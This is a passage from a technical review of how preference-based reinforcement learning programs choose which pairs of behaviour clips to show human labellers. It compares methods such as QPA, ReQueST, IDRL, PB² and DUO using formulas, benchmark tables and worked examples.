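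Other mistakes are worse because they don't average out. A person who overlooks the same detail every time will keep favouring the same kind of clip, and a careless person will sometimes get even an obvious pair wrong. Choosing uncertain pairs could add to the problem, because people would see more close comparisons and are most likely to guess on those. The finding about ties is therefore most likely to hold for people who are alert and willing to say they see no difference.

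### Choosing clips with different movements

Another approach is to look for pairs that should be easy to tell apart. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, do this for robot arms by measuring how the gripper moves. They argue that uncertainty can lead a program to choose clips in which the robot barely moves, which teach little about the task and may attract wrong labels. Their selection method works in three steps:

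1. Draw pairs of clips at random from the agent's past behaviour.
2. Estimate how densely the gripper's positions cluster in each clip, and keep the 30% of pairs with the lowest combined density. A gripper that stays in one place has a high density, so this step favours movement.
3. Find the main direction of movement in each clip using principal component analysis, and choose the pairs whose directions are least alike, as measured by the dot product of the two direction vectors.

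The last step may be flawed because principal component analysis finds the line along which the positions vary most, but not which way the gripper moved along it. Two identical movements could therefore get opposite direction vectors and look completely different unless the program corrects for this, and the published formula includes no correction. A preference for movement could also be unhelpful in tasks where the robot should hold still.

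Ni and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or closing a window, with between 250 and 1,000 labels per task. They also added a second component, which rewards the agent for exploring places that people seem to prefer but that it has rarely visited. With both components, the average success rate rose from 54% to 97% for an existing algorithm called MRN, and from 53% to 86% for another called PEBBLE. Each component alone also helped MRN. The selection method accounted for most of the improvement on the door-lock task, while exploration mattered more on the handle-pressing task.

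In these experiments, a program gave all the answers using the true reward. It can rank any two clips, however similar they look, so the improvement can't have come from easier questions. Clips with a lot of varied movement probably taught the reward model more about the task. The results show that choosing visibly different clips doesn't have to slow learning, but the experiments didn't test whether people find these pairs easier to compare. Easier pairs could still help in practice by reducing mistakes, since performance dropped sharply when the researchers made 10% of the answers wrong.

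### Pairs that are too similar or too different

Making two options as different as possible may not be ideal either. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people also struggle to compare options that have too little in common. Its method, Info-Synth, accounts for this difficulty in the formula that predicts the person's answer.

The formula treats every option as a point in a space and assumes that the person prefers whichever option is closer to an ideal point. Let d_A and d_B be the distances from the ideal to options A and B. The probability that the person prefers A is

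$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = \frac{d_B^2 - d_A^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_A^4 + d_B^4}}$$

where σ₀ sets the overall amount of noise. A common alternative uses only the top of the fraction, multiplied by a constant, so its predictions become more certain the further apart the options are. In Info-Synth, the bottom of the fraction grows too, because the person is assumed to judge distant options less precisely.

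The table shows an example in which all the points lie on a line and the ideal is one unit from the midpoint between the options. The constant in the common formula is 1, and σ₀ is 0.3.

| Distance between the options | Chance of choosing the closer one, common formula | Chance of choosing the closer one, Info-Synth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
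| 200 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Info-Synth builds each question instead of scoring a long list of candidates. It centres the pair on its current estimate of the ideal point, which makes both answers equally likely in advance. It places the two options along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain, and searches for the distance between them that should make the person most confident. As the estimate improves, the options move closer together.

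The assumption about people is plausible, but Nadagouda and colleagues did not measure whether it holds. Under the formula, confidence in an answer depends only on the ratio between the two options' distances from the ideal, however small those distances are. A person whose ideal speed is exactly 5 metres per second would therefore choose 5 over 5.01 as reliably as 5 over 6. This means the formula doesn't fully capture the limits of eyesight that make 4.9 and 5.1 hard to tell apart.

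In the tests on artificial data, where a program gave the answers, Info-Synth clearly beat another method of constructing questions when there was more noise and did about as well when there was very little. However, the other method was not designed for this response formula. A program also gave the answers when the researchers tuned a simulated wheeled robot's controller. Info-Synth did best there, but the program's answers became more reliable as the difference in performance grew, so no two options were too different for it to compare.

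The only human answers in the experiments were stored preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, from three people who had each made between 837 and 1,874 comparisons. The method had to choose from these existing pairs, and it performed about as well as scoring every candidate while taking much less computing time. This shows that the method is efficient, but not that people find its questions easier to answer. The experiments estimated preferences or controller settings, and did not train an agent by reinforcement learning.

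### Whether easy questions teach less

Choosing pairs that are easy to compare could waste labels. If one clip shows a robot walking and the other shows it lying on its back, anyone can answer, but the reward model can probably predict the answer too. The best pairs for learning might be the ones that people find difficult.

But a question can be easy for the person even when the model can't predict the answer. In the plate example, the robot could ask about 2 and 8 metres per second instead of 4.9 and 5.1. Both pairs are centred on 5, so a correct answer rules out the same half of the range. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the owner's preferred speed, and the owner answers according to Bradley-Terry. The owner then picks the better speed from the close pair at most 55% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.005, compared with 0.52 for the wide pair.

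Bıyık and colleagues tested whether people find questions chosen by mutual information easier to answer than questions chosen by volume removal. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and tossing, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each method, without knowing which were which. People rated the mutual-information questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions.

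Volume removal is a weak baseline, however, because it can favour nearly identical clips. The study with people did not include random questions, and in simulation, choosing questions by mutual information led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides further support. Its method learns to place clearly distinguishable clips far apart, then chooses less ambiguous pairs. When learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, it outperformed the alternatives with both imperfect synthetic teachers and real human feedback.

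The objection is stronger later in training. Once the answers have narrowed the preferred speed to between 4.9 and 5.1, any question that splits this range evenly offers two options whose rewards differ by at most 0.2, however different the speeds are. Eventually, no easy question is informative. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, mutual information reduced wrong answers mainly among the early questions. Later, the program has to present harder questions and let people call a tie, or stop if the remaining differences are too small to matter.

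## Whether the question concerns what the agent now does

A question can be informative and easy to answer, yet concern behaviour that the agent gave up long ago. Many training programs take their clips from a replay buffer, a store of the agent's past experience. Some clips may show a robot rolling on its back, although its current policy already keeps it on its feet. Comparing two of these clips teaches the reward model something about rolling, but may not help the robot learn to walk.

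In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hu, Li and colleagues think this explains why carefully chosen questions often do only slightly better than random ones.

### The argument for recent clips

Hu and colleagues start from the idea that a label improves the reward model mainly for behaviour like that in the labelled clips. The policy learns mainly from the situations it visits. But rules based on uncertainty often pick clips from outside those situations, because they do not favour behaviour that the agent still produces. Many labels therefore improve the reward model for behaviour that has little effect on what the agent learns next.

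Neural networks generalise, so a label on an old clip can still improve predictions for new behaviour. The algorithms in question are also off-policy, which means that the agent learns from stored as well as new experience. PEBBLE, for example, recalculates the rewards of everything in its replay buffer whenever the reward model changes, then trains the policy on random samples from the buffer. A label on an old clip can therefore affect the policy even if the agent never returns to that behaviour.

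The mismatch comes from storing old experience. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues took their clips from the agent's latest behaviour, so their method largely avoided the mismatch. But on-policy methods like theirs need far more experience in the environment, so later researchers moved to replay buffers.

To show the mismatch, Hu and colleagues used a task in which a point moves across a square from (1, 1) to a goal at (10, 10), by up to one unit in each direction per step. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. A synthetic teacher answered eight queries, one at a time, each comparing two five-step clips. The researchers ran PEBBLE with three ways of choosing the pairs: at random from stored experience, by disagreement between reward models, or from the most recent behaviour. The first query was random in every case.

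Clips chosen at random or by disagreement typically lay outside the area that the current policy visited. The agents learned much better from questions about recent clips. Their learned reward discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward did, which may have made it easier to learn from.

The researchers found the same mismatch on three simulated walking and running tasks, where they measured how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried clips. This likelihood was low with PEBBLE's usual selection. Switching to recent clips, with nothing else changed, raised both the likelihood and the agents' returns. This is better evidence for their argument than the main benchmark results, which come from a method that also changes how the policy trains.

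### The remedy

That method, QPA (short for query-policy alignment), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It draws pairs at random from the latest 10 trajectories on most tasks, while PEBBLE's settings allow for 100. It needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement.
2. It takes half of the policy's training examples from these recent trajectories and the other half from the whole replay buffer.
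3. It cuts many shorter pairs of clips out of each labelled pair and gives them all the same answer, so that the reward model has more examples to learn from.

An error bound in the paper's appendix gives a reason for the first two changes. The agent learns which actions to take from a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action and then following the current policy. Let ε be an upper limit on the reward model's average error over the current policy's behaviour. Let α be a similar limit on the error from fitting the Q-function to the learned rewards. The average gap between the estimated Q-function and the true one is then at most

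$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. A reward error of ε contributes ε now, γε at the next step, γ²ε at the one after, and so on, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). The experiments used a γ of 0.99, so an average reward error of 0.01 could produce an error of 1 in the Q-function. Asking about recent clips should reduce ε, and training on recent experience should reduce α.

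Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuition, not a tight guarantee. Its averages cover only what the current policy does, so it doesn't limit the errors in the agent's estimates for alternative actions. This gap matters for their argument because the agent has to compare its present actions with those alternatives to improve.

### Results with recent clips

A synthetic teacher answered the queries in the benchmark tests. PEBBLE and a later method, SURF, chose pairs by disagreement among three reward models. SURF also trained on extra labels that the reward model generated when its predictions had high confidence. The table shows returns, or success rates for the door task, averaged over five training runs.

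| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking (100) | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running (100) | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking (1,000) | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing (5,000) | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing (10,000) | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door (3,000) | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

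QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 combinations of task and label budget that Hu and colleagues list. But results varied a lot between runs. On the Quadruped walking task, the standard deviation was about 300 for both QPA and PEBBLE, larger than the difference between their averages.

When Hu and colleagues added the changes one at a time, using recent clips helped, and combining them with recent training experience was essential to the method's success. The extra short clips helped on most tasks but not all. In a small test, two human labellers gave 100 answers about the running cheetah, and QPA again learned more from these answers than PEBBLE did.

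The pool of recent behaviour can be too large or too small. With 50 trajectories instead of 10, QPA lost its advantage on the Quadruped running task. Reducing the pool to five did not always help, possibly because the two clips in a pair were then too alike to be informative.

Hu and colleagues also tested a mixture, drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell. They concluded that using queries to explore can waste feedback, because a random draw from the buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by chance.

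This is a good reason not to pick old clips at random. But the replay buffer contains only behaviour the agent has already tried, so the test can't show whether labels on untried behaviour would help. It also doesn't rule out a more selective search of the buffer. *UBP2* (2026) ranks pairs from the whole buffer by a combination of predicted preference and uncertainty, so it can still choose an old clip that looks promising.

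### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

If the reward model gives too much reward to a behaviour the agent has never tried, training will push the agent towards it. Clips of the behaviour will then appear among the recent trajectories, and people can correct the error. Trying the behaviour does little harm in a simulation, but a real robot may break something or hurt someone before anyone sees the clip.

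Hu and colleagues illustrate their argument with a robot trying to pick up blocks. The program queries its overseer about behaviour that could harm people, and the answer doesn't help the robot learn to grasp. They treat this question as wasted. It may be wasted for the robot's next few hours of practice, but the overseer would surely want to answer it before the robot can harm anybody.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method for asking such questions in advance. It first trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, which in the paper's experiments came mostly from random actions. It then uses the model to generate trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing pairs. An ensemble of classifiers learns to predict these labels, and each label has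 a fixed reward, such as 1 for good, −10 for unsafe and 0 for neutral.

ReQueST invents trajectories with four different aims:

- **High uncertainty:** the classifiers disagree about the labels.
- **High predicted reward:** the person can catch behaviour that the reward model wrongly considers good.
- **Low predicted reward:** the person can check whether the reward model has the right idea of what is unsafe.
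- **Novelty:** the trajectory is far from anything the person has already labelled.

For each aim, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J(τ) measures how well the trajectory serves the aim and p(τ) is its probability under the model of the environment. Lowering λ allows less realistic trajectories, which may be more informative but harder for a person to understand.

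In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations showed neutral steps on the way to the goal and good steps inside it, further up and to the right. The reward model wrongly predicted that going even further in that direction would also be good. ReQueST's high-reward trajectories therefore landed in the far corner, beyond the goal, which exposed the error before any agent could exploit it. A simulated user labelled these trajectories neutral, and after a few more queries the high-reward trajectories gathered inside the goal.

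Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with a method that asked about the behaviour of an agent maximising the current learned reward. During training, the agent started far from a trap and rarely came near it, but in the final test it started close to the trap. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The reward model trained on the agent's own behaviour identified none of the unsafe states, and its agent failed 75% of the time.

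The researchers designed this task to favour invented questions by making the trap almost impossible to find from the starting point used in training. When they tested the agents from that same starting point, ReQueST did about as well as the alternatives or worse. The same was true of a digit-recognition task. Labels on realistic behaviour were more useful when the agent would face the same situations again.

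A car-racing game was an exception because ReQueST did better even though training and testing had the same starting conditions. The other methods' queries lacked variety and rarely showed the car leaving the road, so their reward models couldn't reliably tell safe from unsafe driving. Queries that cover a wider range of behaviour can therefore help even when the environment stays the same, if important mistakes are rare in ordinary behaviour.

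These results don't carry over directly to pairs of clips, because a label on every step is much more detailed than one answer about two clips, and a simulated user gave all the labels. ReQueST also needs a good model of the environment, and collecting the data for it may involve unsafe behaviour. A follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), cut instances of unsafe behaviour by about a factor of ten compared with what reinforcement learning typically requires. The number could come close to zero if people can collect the initial data safely.

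### Errors that keep the agent away

A reward model can also give good behaviour too little reward. Training then steers the agent away from that behaviour, so it never appears in recent clips and nobody can correct the error. The agent may end up behaving in a mediocre way while the reward model becomes very accurate about that behaviour.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) gives an example from a simulated navigation task. After the first four answers, the reward model favoured the wrong region. QPA's later questions were about behaviour in and around that region, and its agent was still stuck there after 20 answers. PB² started with the same answers and found a path to the better region.

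PB² trains three agents at once and compares clips from different agents. One agent maximises only the learned reward. The others also earn a bonus for visiting places where a separate neural network can identify which agent is acting. They receive this bonus only while their predicted return is at least 90% of the first agent's. This keeps the questions fairly close to current behaviour but makes them more varied.

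The next table gives the average true return in the navigation experiments, where higher is better. Returns in the open area are negative, so the best ones are closest to zero.

| Task and number of labels | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open area (4) | −211 | −406 | −324 |
| Open area (6) | −141 | −285 | −156 |
| Open area (8) | −179 | −235 | −196 |
| Open area (10) | −127 | −112 | −165 |
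| Maze (8) | 19 | 31 | 33 |
| Maze (12) | 85 | 64 | 81 |
| Maze (16) | 132 | 116 | 91 |
| Maze (20) | 146 | 111 | 98 |

PEBBLE had higher average returns than QPA when there were very few labels, but QPA overtook it in both tasks as the number of labels grew. One explanation is that older clips help when the reward model captures the goal only roughly, and recent clips help more once the agent is heading roughly toward that goal. The evidence for this is weak, since each figure comes from five runs and QPA's results in the open area varied widely. Hu and colleagues also found that recent clips had a clear advantage in their own, simpler navigation task when there were eight labels.

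On the larger locomotion tasks, PB² and QPA performed about equally well with a perfect synthetic teacher. PB² did better with a teacher that answered at random when the true returns of two clips were within 10% of each other. With that teacher, PB² reached a return of about 750 on the Walker walking task, compared with around 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Driss and colleagues attribute this to PB²'s clips being easier to tell apart. The advantage on these tasks may therefore come mostly from more reliable answers rather than wider coverage.

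Using several reward models also didn't automatically produce variety. When Driss and colleagues removed the bonus and gave each agent its own reward model from an ensemble, the results were very similar to QPA's, because the models were so alike that they led the agents to similar places. This fits the earlier doubts about whether disagreement in a small ensemble captures all of the reward model's uncertainty.

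Another way to widen coverage is to change how the agent explores, then ask people about what it finds. Ni and colleagues do this with their bonus for visiting places that the agent has rarely visited and that people seem to prefer. QPA itself relies on exploration, because its learning algorithm rewards varied actions. Hu and colleagues found that this exploration was important to QPA's performance.

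Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They show that a reward model can be reliable on behaviour like that in its labelled clips but unreliable on unfamiliar behaviour. Their method encourages the agent to explore just beyond its current behaviour and mixes queries about new trajectories with queries about familiar ones. Unlike the mixture that hurt QPA, this one adds clips of new behaviour rather than old.

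### Asking what would change the best policy

A program can choose questions whose answers would help it decide what the agent should do, instead of choosing between questions about current and unfamiliar behaviour. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that gathers food for a person. The robot can take only four steps and doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods. Two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

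A rule designed to learn the whole reward function would select questions about all four foods. Asking only about the robot's current route could also be wasteful, because that route includes the cherry. A rating for the cherry would change the predicted return of both routes by the same amount, so their order would stay the same.

The method, known as IDRL, makes this idea general. It first draws several plausible reward functions from a Bayesian reward model and trains a candidate policy for each. It then chooses a question in two steps. Let G(π) be the return of policy π, which is uncertain because the reward is uncertain. The program first finds the two candidate policies with the most uncertain difference in return:

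$$\pi_1,\pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\big)$$

It then picks the question q whose answer y is expected to give the most information about that difference:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,(q,y)\big)$$

Suppose one route in the food example collects the apple and the other the corn, and the robot's uncertainties about the foods' rewards are independent, each with a variance of 1. The difference in return is then the apple's reward minus the corn's, with a variance of 2. An exact rating for the cherry or the pear would leave that variance at 2. An exact rating for the apple would reduce it to 1, and one for the corn would then reduce it to zero.

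Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A synthetic expert rated single clips from a fixed exploration policy that covered the whole corridor. The table shows regret after 20 ratings, which is the gap between the trained policy's true return and the best return.

| How the program chose questions | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
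| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first selected clips near the robot's starting point, then shifted to other parts of the corridor as the policy improved. It found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. This supports Hu and colleagues' claim that a reward model doesn't have to be equally good everywhere. However, the corridor favored IDRL because the exploration policy supplied many clips from places that didn't matter yet.

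Training the candidate policies takes a lot of computation. The full version needed about 40 hours per experiment, while the simpler rules took two or three. Updating the candidates only once reduced this to 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but lost much of the improvement.

The results were more mixed when Lindner and colleagues used a neural network reward model and comparisons of clips. With 1,400 synthetic answers on each of eight standard robot tasks, IDRL learned faster on average than random selection. It was clearly better on the one-legged Hopper, about equal on Walker, and worse on HalfCheetah. Some of the difference came from which clips were available, because IDRL could also ask about clips of its candidate policies. IDRL usually did worse without them.

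Later work uses the same idea in other settings. *OPRIDE* (2026) learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and uses disagreement between estimates of future reward to look for queries that are informative about the best policy. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) also samples a plausible reward function and trains a policy for it, then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from an earlier policy.

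Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that in one version of their method, total regret over T rounds grows roughly with the square root of T. The limit on average regret per round therefore halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the program can reliably find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it samples. Their main test used synthetic answers and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

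A question whose answer can't change the best policy in one environment may change it in another. If a new obstacle blocked both of the food robot's routes, the robot's best destination could depend on the pear's reward. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to train a reward model that generalises, and suggest choosing questions that lead to good policies across a range of environments.

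## Avoiding redundant questions in a batch

The rules described so far score each question separately, but people usually answer questions in batches. In the walking experiments of Lee and colleagues, the program paused training periodically and asked its synthetic teacher 50 to 200 questions at once. If the program refitted the reward model and rescored every candidate after each answer, a real person would have to wait. Batches also let several people work in parallel, as long as they want the same thing from the agent. However, the program has to choose all the questions in a batch before it sees any of the answers.

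Slightly changing one of the clips hardly affects how informative a question is, so similar questions get similar scores. Near-copies of the highest-scoring question will probably have the next-highest scores, and the ten highest-scoring questions may then be ten versions of the same one.

Three equally likely reward models predict probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for pair B. Its mutual information is 0.245, and an exact copy would have the same score. But if the program rescored the copy after an answer to pair B, the score would be only 0.151. Another pair, for which the same three models predict 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, also starts at 0.245, but its score after an answer to pair B would still average 0.222. Pair B and this second pair therefore give about 0.47 together, compared with 0.40 for pair B and its copy.

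Repeating a question in a batch is useful only because people's answers are noisy, and a second answer helps average out mistakes.

Ideally, the program would score whole batches instead of single questions, but there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 questions from 200, and scoring one batch exactly means considering all 1,024 possible sets of answers. Kaufmann and colleagues write that diversity is especially important when a program asks many questions, but that researchers rarely select for it in a batch because the computation is intractable.

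### Trading information against spread

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) replaced the full search with four approximations. The program first draws 500,000 pairs of trajectories at random, scores each pair separately, and keeps the best 200. It then picks 10 of these to show the person. To measure how similar two questions are, it describes each one by a vector ψ, the difference between the features of its two trajectories. In the driving task, the features are the car's speed, its heading, and its distances from the lane and from other cars. Two questions with similar vectors would give the program similar information.

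The four methods differ in how they pick the final 10:

- Greedy selection takes the 10 highest scores and ignores similarity.
- Medoid selection sorts the 200 questions into 10 clusters and takes the most central question from each. A question's score only affects whether it gets into the 200.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but only with questions on the outer edge of the set, which tend to lie further apart.
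- Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats this until 10 are left.

In the extended version of this work, Biyik and colleagues added a fifth method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. The program builds a matrix L with one row and one column for each question. In its simplest form, the entry for questions i and j is

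$$L_{ij} = q_i\,q_j\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where q is a question's score and σ sets how close two questions must be to count as similar. The exponential is the similarity s, which is 1 for identical questions and close to 0 for very different ones. The value of a batch is the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its questions. For two questions, this is

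$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

Two near-copies that both score 0.245 and have a similarity of 0.99 give a determinant of about 0.00007. Replacing one of them with a question that scores only 0.2 but has a similarity of 0.3 to the other raises the determinant to about 0.0022, or about 30 times as much. The program can also raise the scores to a higher power to give information more weight relative to spread. Finding the batch with the largest determinant is intractable, so the program adds one question at a time, always choosing the one that increases the determinant most.

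Biyik and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions for each. A synthetic user answered 60 questions per run, or 90 on the Lunar Lander task. The researchers measured how closely the direction of the learned feature weights matched that of the true weights. The determinant method did significantly better than all the others on four tasks, and successive elimination did best on Lunar Lander. Across all the tasks, the order from best to worst was the determinant method, successive elimination, boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. A general-purpose search for the best joint batch, limited to the computing time of the slowest batch method, ranked between successive elimination and boundary medoids.

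The synthetic users in this comparison never made mistakes, so repeating a question added no information, which probably exaggerates the benefit of spreading out the questions. But Bıyık and Sadigh had also tested the first four methods with noisy answers on a simple linear system. All three methods that spread out the questions beat greedy selection there too, although the test had only 10 runs and some differences among the three were not statistically significant.

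Bıyık and Sadigh also prove a guarantee for greedy selection and successive elimination, but it is weak. Both methods always keep the single best question, and the proof assumes that the other nine in the batch contribute nothing. A batch method may therefore need about 30 times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove 95% as much volume, compared with about three times as many when the program asks one question at a time. Greedy selection and successive elimination have the same guarantee, so the proof gives no reason to prefer a varied batch.

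Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also use a determinant, both to choose questions and to decide when to ask them. Their program collects pairs of trajectories without showing them to anyone until the determinant, which measures how much the pairs could reveal about the feature weights, has grown by a set factor (two in the experiments). The program then picks pairs greedily and stops when their determinant reaches the value it would have if every collected pair were asked about once.

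The determinant is higher when the questions are varied. For example, suppose there are two features and the determinant starts at 1. Asking twice about a one-unit difference in the first feature raises it to 3, while asking once about each feature raises it to 4. Swapping the two clips in a question doesn't change the determinant, but in the distance-based methods it reverses the sign of ψ, so the same question can look very different unless the program corrects for this.

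In the pole-balancing test, the version with this selection step performed best of the three tested. It used significantly fewer questions than the version that asked about every pair, which used as many as 150.

### What batches save and what they cost

The main practical benefit of batches is speed. Bıyık and Sadigh recorded the average time in seconds to generate each question. The ranges cover their four batch methods.

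| Task | One question at a time | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.3–5.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 3.8–4.1 |
| Tossing an object | 149.3 | 3.8–4.3 |

At these speeds, computing 100 questions about tossing would take over four hours one at a time, but about seven minutes in batches. The extended version reports 36 to 146 seconds per question for the one-at-a-time method and about 3 to 4 seconds for the batch methods. Choosing a varied batch takes hardly any longer than choosing a greedy one, so there is little reason to accept near-duplicate questions to save time.

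The comparison isn't entirely fair to asking one question at a time, because that method searched all possible trajectories for each new question, while the batch methods chose from a fixed set. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but point out that a batch method has to calculate the scores only once for every 10 questions. The one-at-a-time method learned the most per answer on the linear system, as expected, but did poorly on Lunar Lander and the tossing task, apparently because its search got stuck on bad questions.

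Larger batches save more time but require more answers, because the later questions in each batch rely on outdated scores. Both papers suggest, but do not test, starting with small batches and increasing their size, since the early answers change the scores most.

Ten people also taught the program their preferences by answering questions that successive elimination chose in batches of 10. Each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing. After about 70 answers the simulated car drove sensibly, and after about 100 the tosses looked reasonable. The program also picked up individual differences, such as which of two baskets a person preferred. But nobody answered questions chosen by another method, so the study shows only that successive elimination can work with real people, not how many answers the varied batches saved.

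### How DUO combines three criteria

Hand-picked features make it easy to measure how similar two questions are, but most deep reinforcement learning has no such features. Even a varied batch may also consist of questions about behaviour that the agent has abandoned. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. The name stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, though the method applies the on-policy criterion first, then uncertainty, then diversity.

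First, it looks for trajectories that the current policy would be likely to produce. For each trajectory τ in the replay buffer, it adds up the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions:

$$O(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The program then converts this sum into a number of standard deviations above or below the buffer's average. It never selects trajectories below the average, and it selects the others with a probability proportional to their distance above it. For example, if three trajectories lie 1 below, 0.5 above and 1.5 above, their chances are 0%, 25% and 75%. The program then cuts the selected trajectories into clips and pairs them at random.

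QPA, Hu and colleagues' method for correcting query-policy misalignment, uses only the most recent trajectories. DUO can also use an old trajectory if the current policy would still behave as it shows.

Second, DUO ranks the pairs by epistemic uncertainty, which it estimates with an ensemble of three reward models. It discards every pair for which all three favour the same clip, then ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probabilities. Predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a gap of 0.8, while three predictions of 0.5 have a gap of zero. Feng and colleagues chose this measure because estimating variance or mutual information accurately may require many more ensemble members.

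The first part of this step can remove useful questions. Predictions of 0.01, 0.11 and 0.21 all favour the same clip, so DUO discards the pair. It keeps a pair with predictions of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, which are equally spread out but give only about a third as much mutual information.

Third, DUO removes redundant questions. It represents each pair by the difference in predicted reward between the two clips at every time step, so a pair of 50-step clips becomes a list of 50 numbers. The k-means algorithm groups similar lists into clusters, and DUO asks about the pair closest to the centre of each cluster. DUO chooses the number of clusters with the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another one would make the groups only slightly tighter. If many of the uncertain pairs are alike, the person gets fewer questions.

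Feng and colleagues compare predicted rewards instead of the robot's positions because a robot can fail in many ways. It can lie on its back, side or face, and a batch that covers all of these positions may teach the reward model little about walking. This may also help explain why the coverage rule that Lee and colleagues tested, which compared positions, did no better than random selection.

DUO's drawback is that it uses the reward model's own representation to group similar questions. If that representation misses an important difference between two behaviours, questions about them can end up in the same cluster, and DUO may leave out the one that would have exposed the mistake. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the representation may ignore some features of the trajectories.

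Removing near-copies from a batch can't add variety that the agent's behaviour lacks. Driss and colleagues argue that an agent trained on the current reward model produces increasingly similar clips, which is why PB² trains several agents. They found that three or four were enough. With only about 10 answers per round, using more agents left fewer rounds of learning.

### DUO's results

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, and with four other methods based on PEBBLE, including SURF, MRN and QPA. A synthetic teacher answered the questions, and the results are averages over five training runs. All methods had the same maximum number of questions for each task.

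| Task | Maximum number of questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 200 | DUO best |
| Cheetah, running | 200 | QPA slightly better |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | DUO clearly best, close to training on the true reward |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | DUO clearly best |
| Opening a drawer | 4,000 | DUO clearly best |
| Opening a door | 4,000 or 5,000 | All similar at the end, DUO fastest |
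| Opening a window | 400 | DUO clearly best |

On the door task, DUO used only about 2,760 questions, while the other methods used almost all they were allowed. The paper gives two different limits for this task, so the saving is roughly 30% or 45%, depending on which is correct. This is the most direct evidence that DUO can reach the same result with fewer answers. On the other tasks, DUO achieved more with the same number.

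DUO also did better than most other methods when the budgets were smaller (500 questions for the Quadruped and 2,000 for the drawer). Doubling the planned batch size made little difference to its final performance on the Quadruped and sweeping tasks, because the clustering step determines how many questions to ask.

On the Quadruped, DUO still did better than the other methods when the teacher had one of several human weaknesses, except that QPA did slightly better with the teacher that sometimes gave the wrong answer. The results on Walker were similar. DUO may have done worse than QPA with that teacher because it asks fewer repeated questions, so a wrong answer has fewer correct ones to offset it. Feng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

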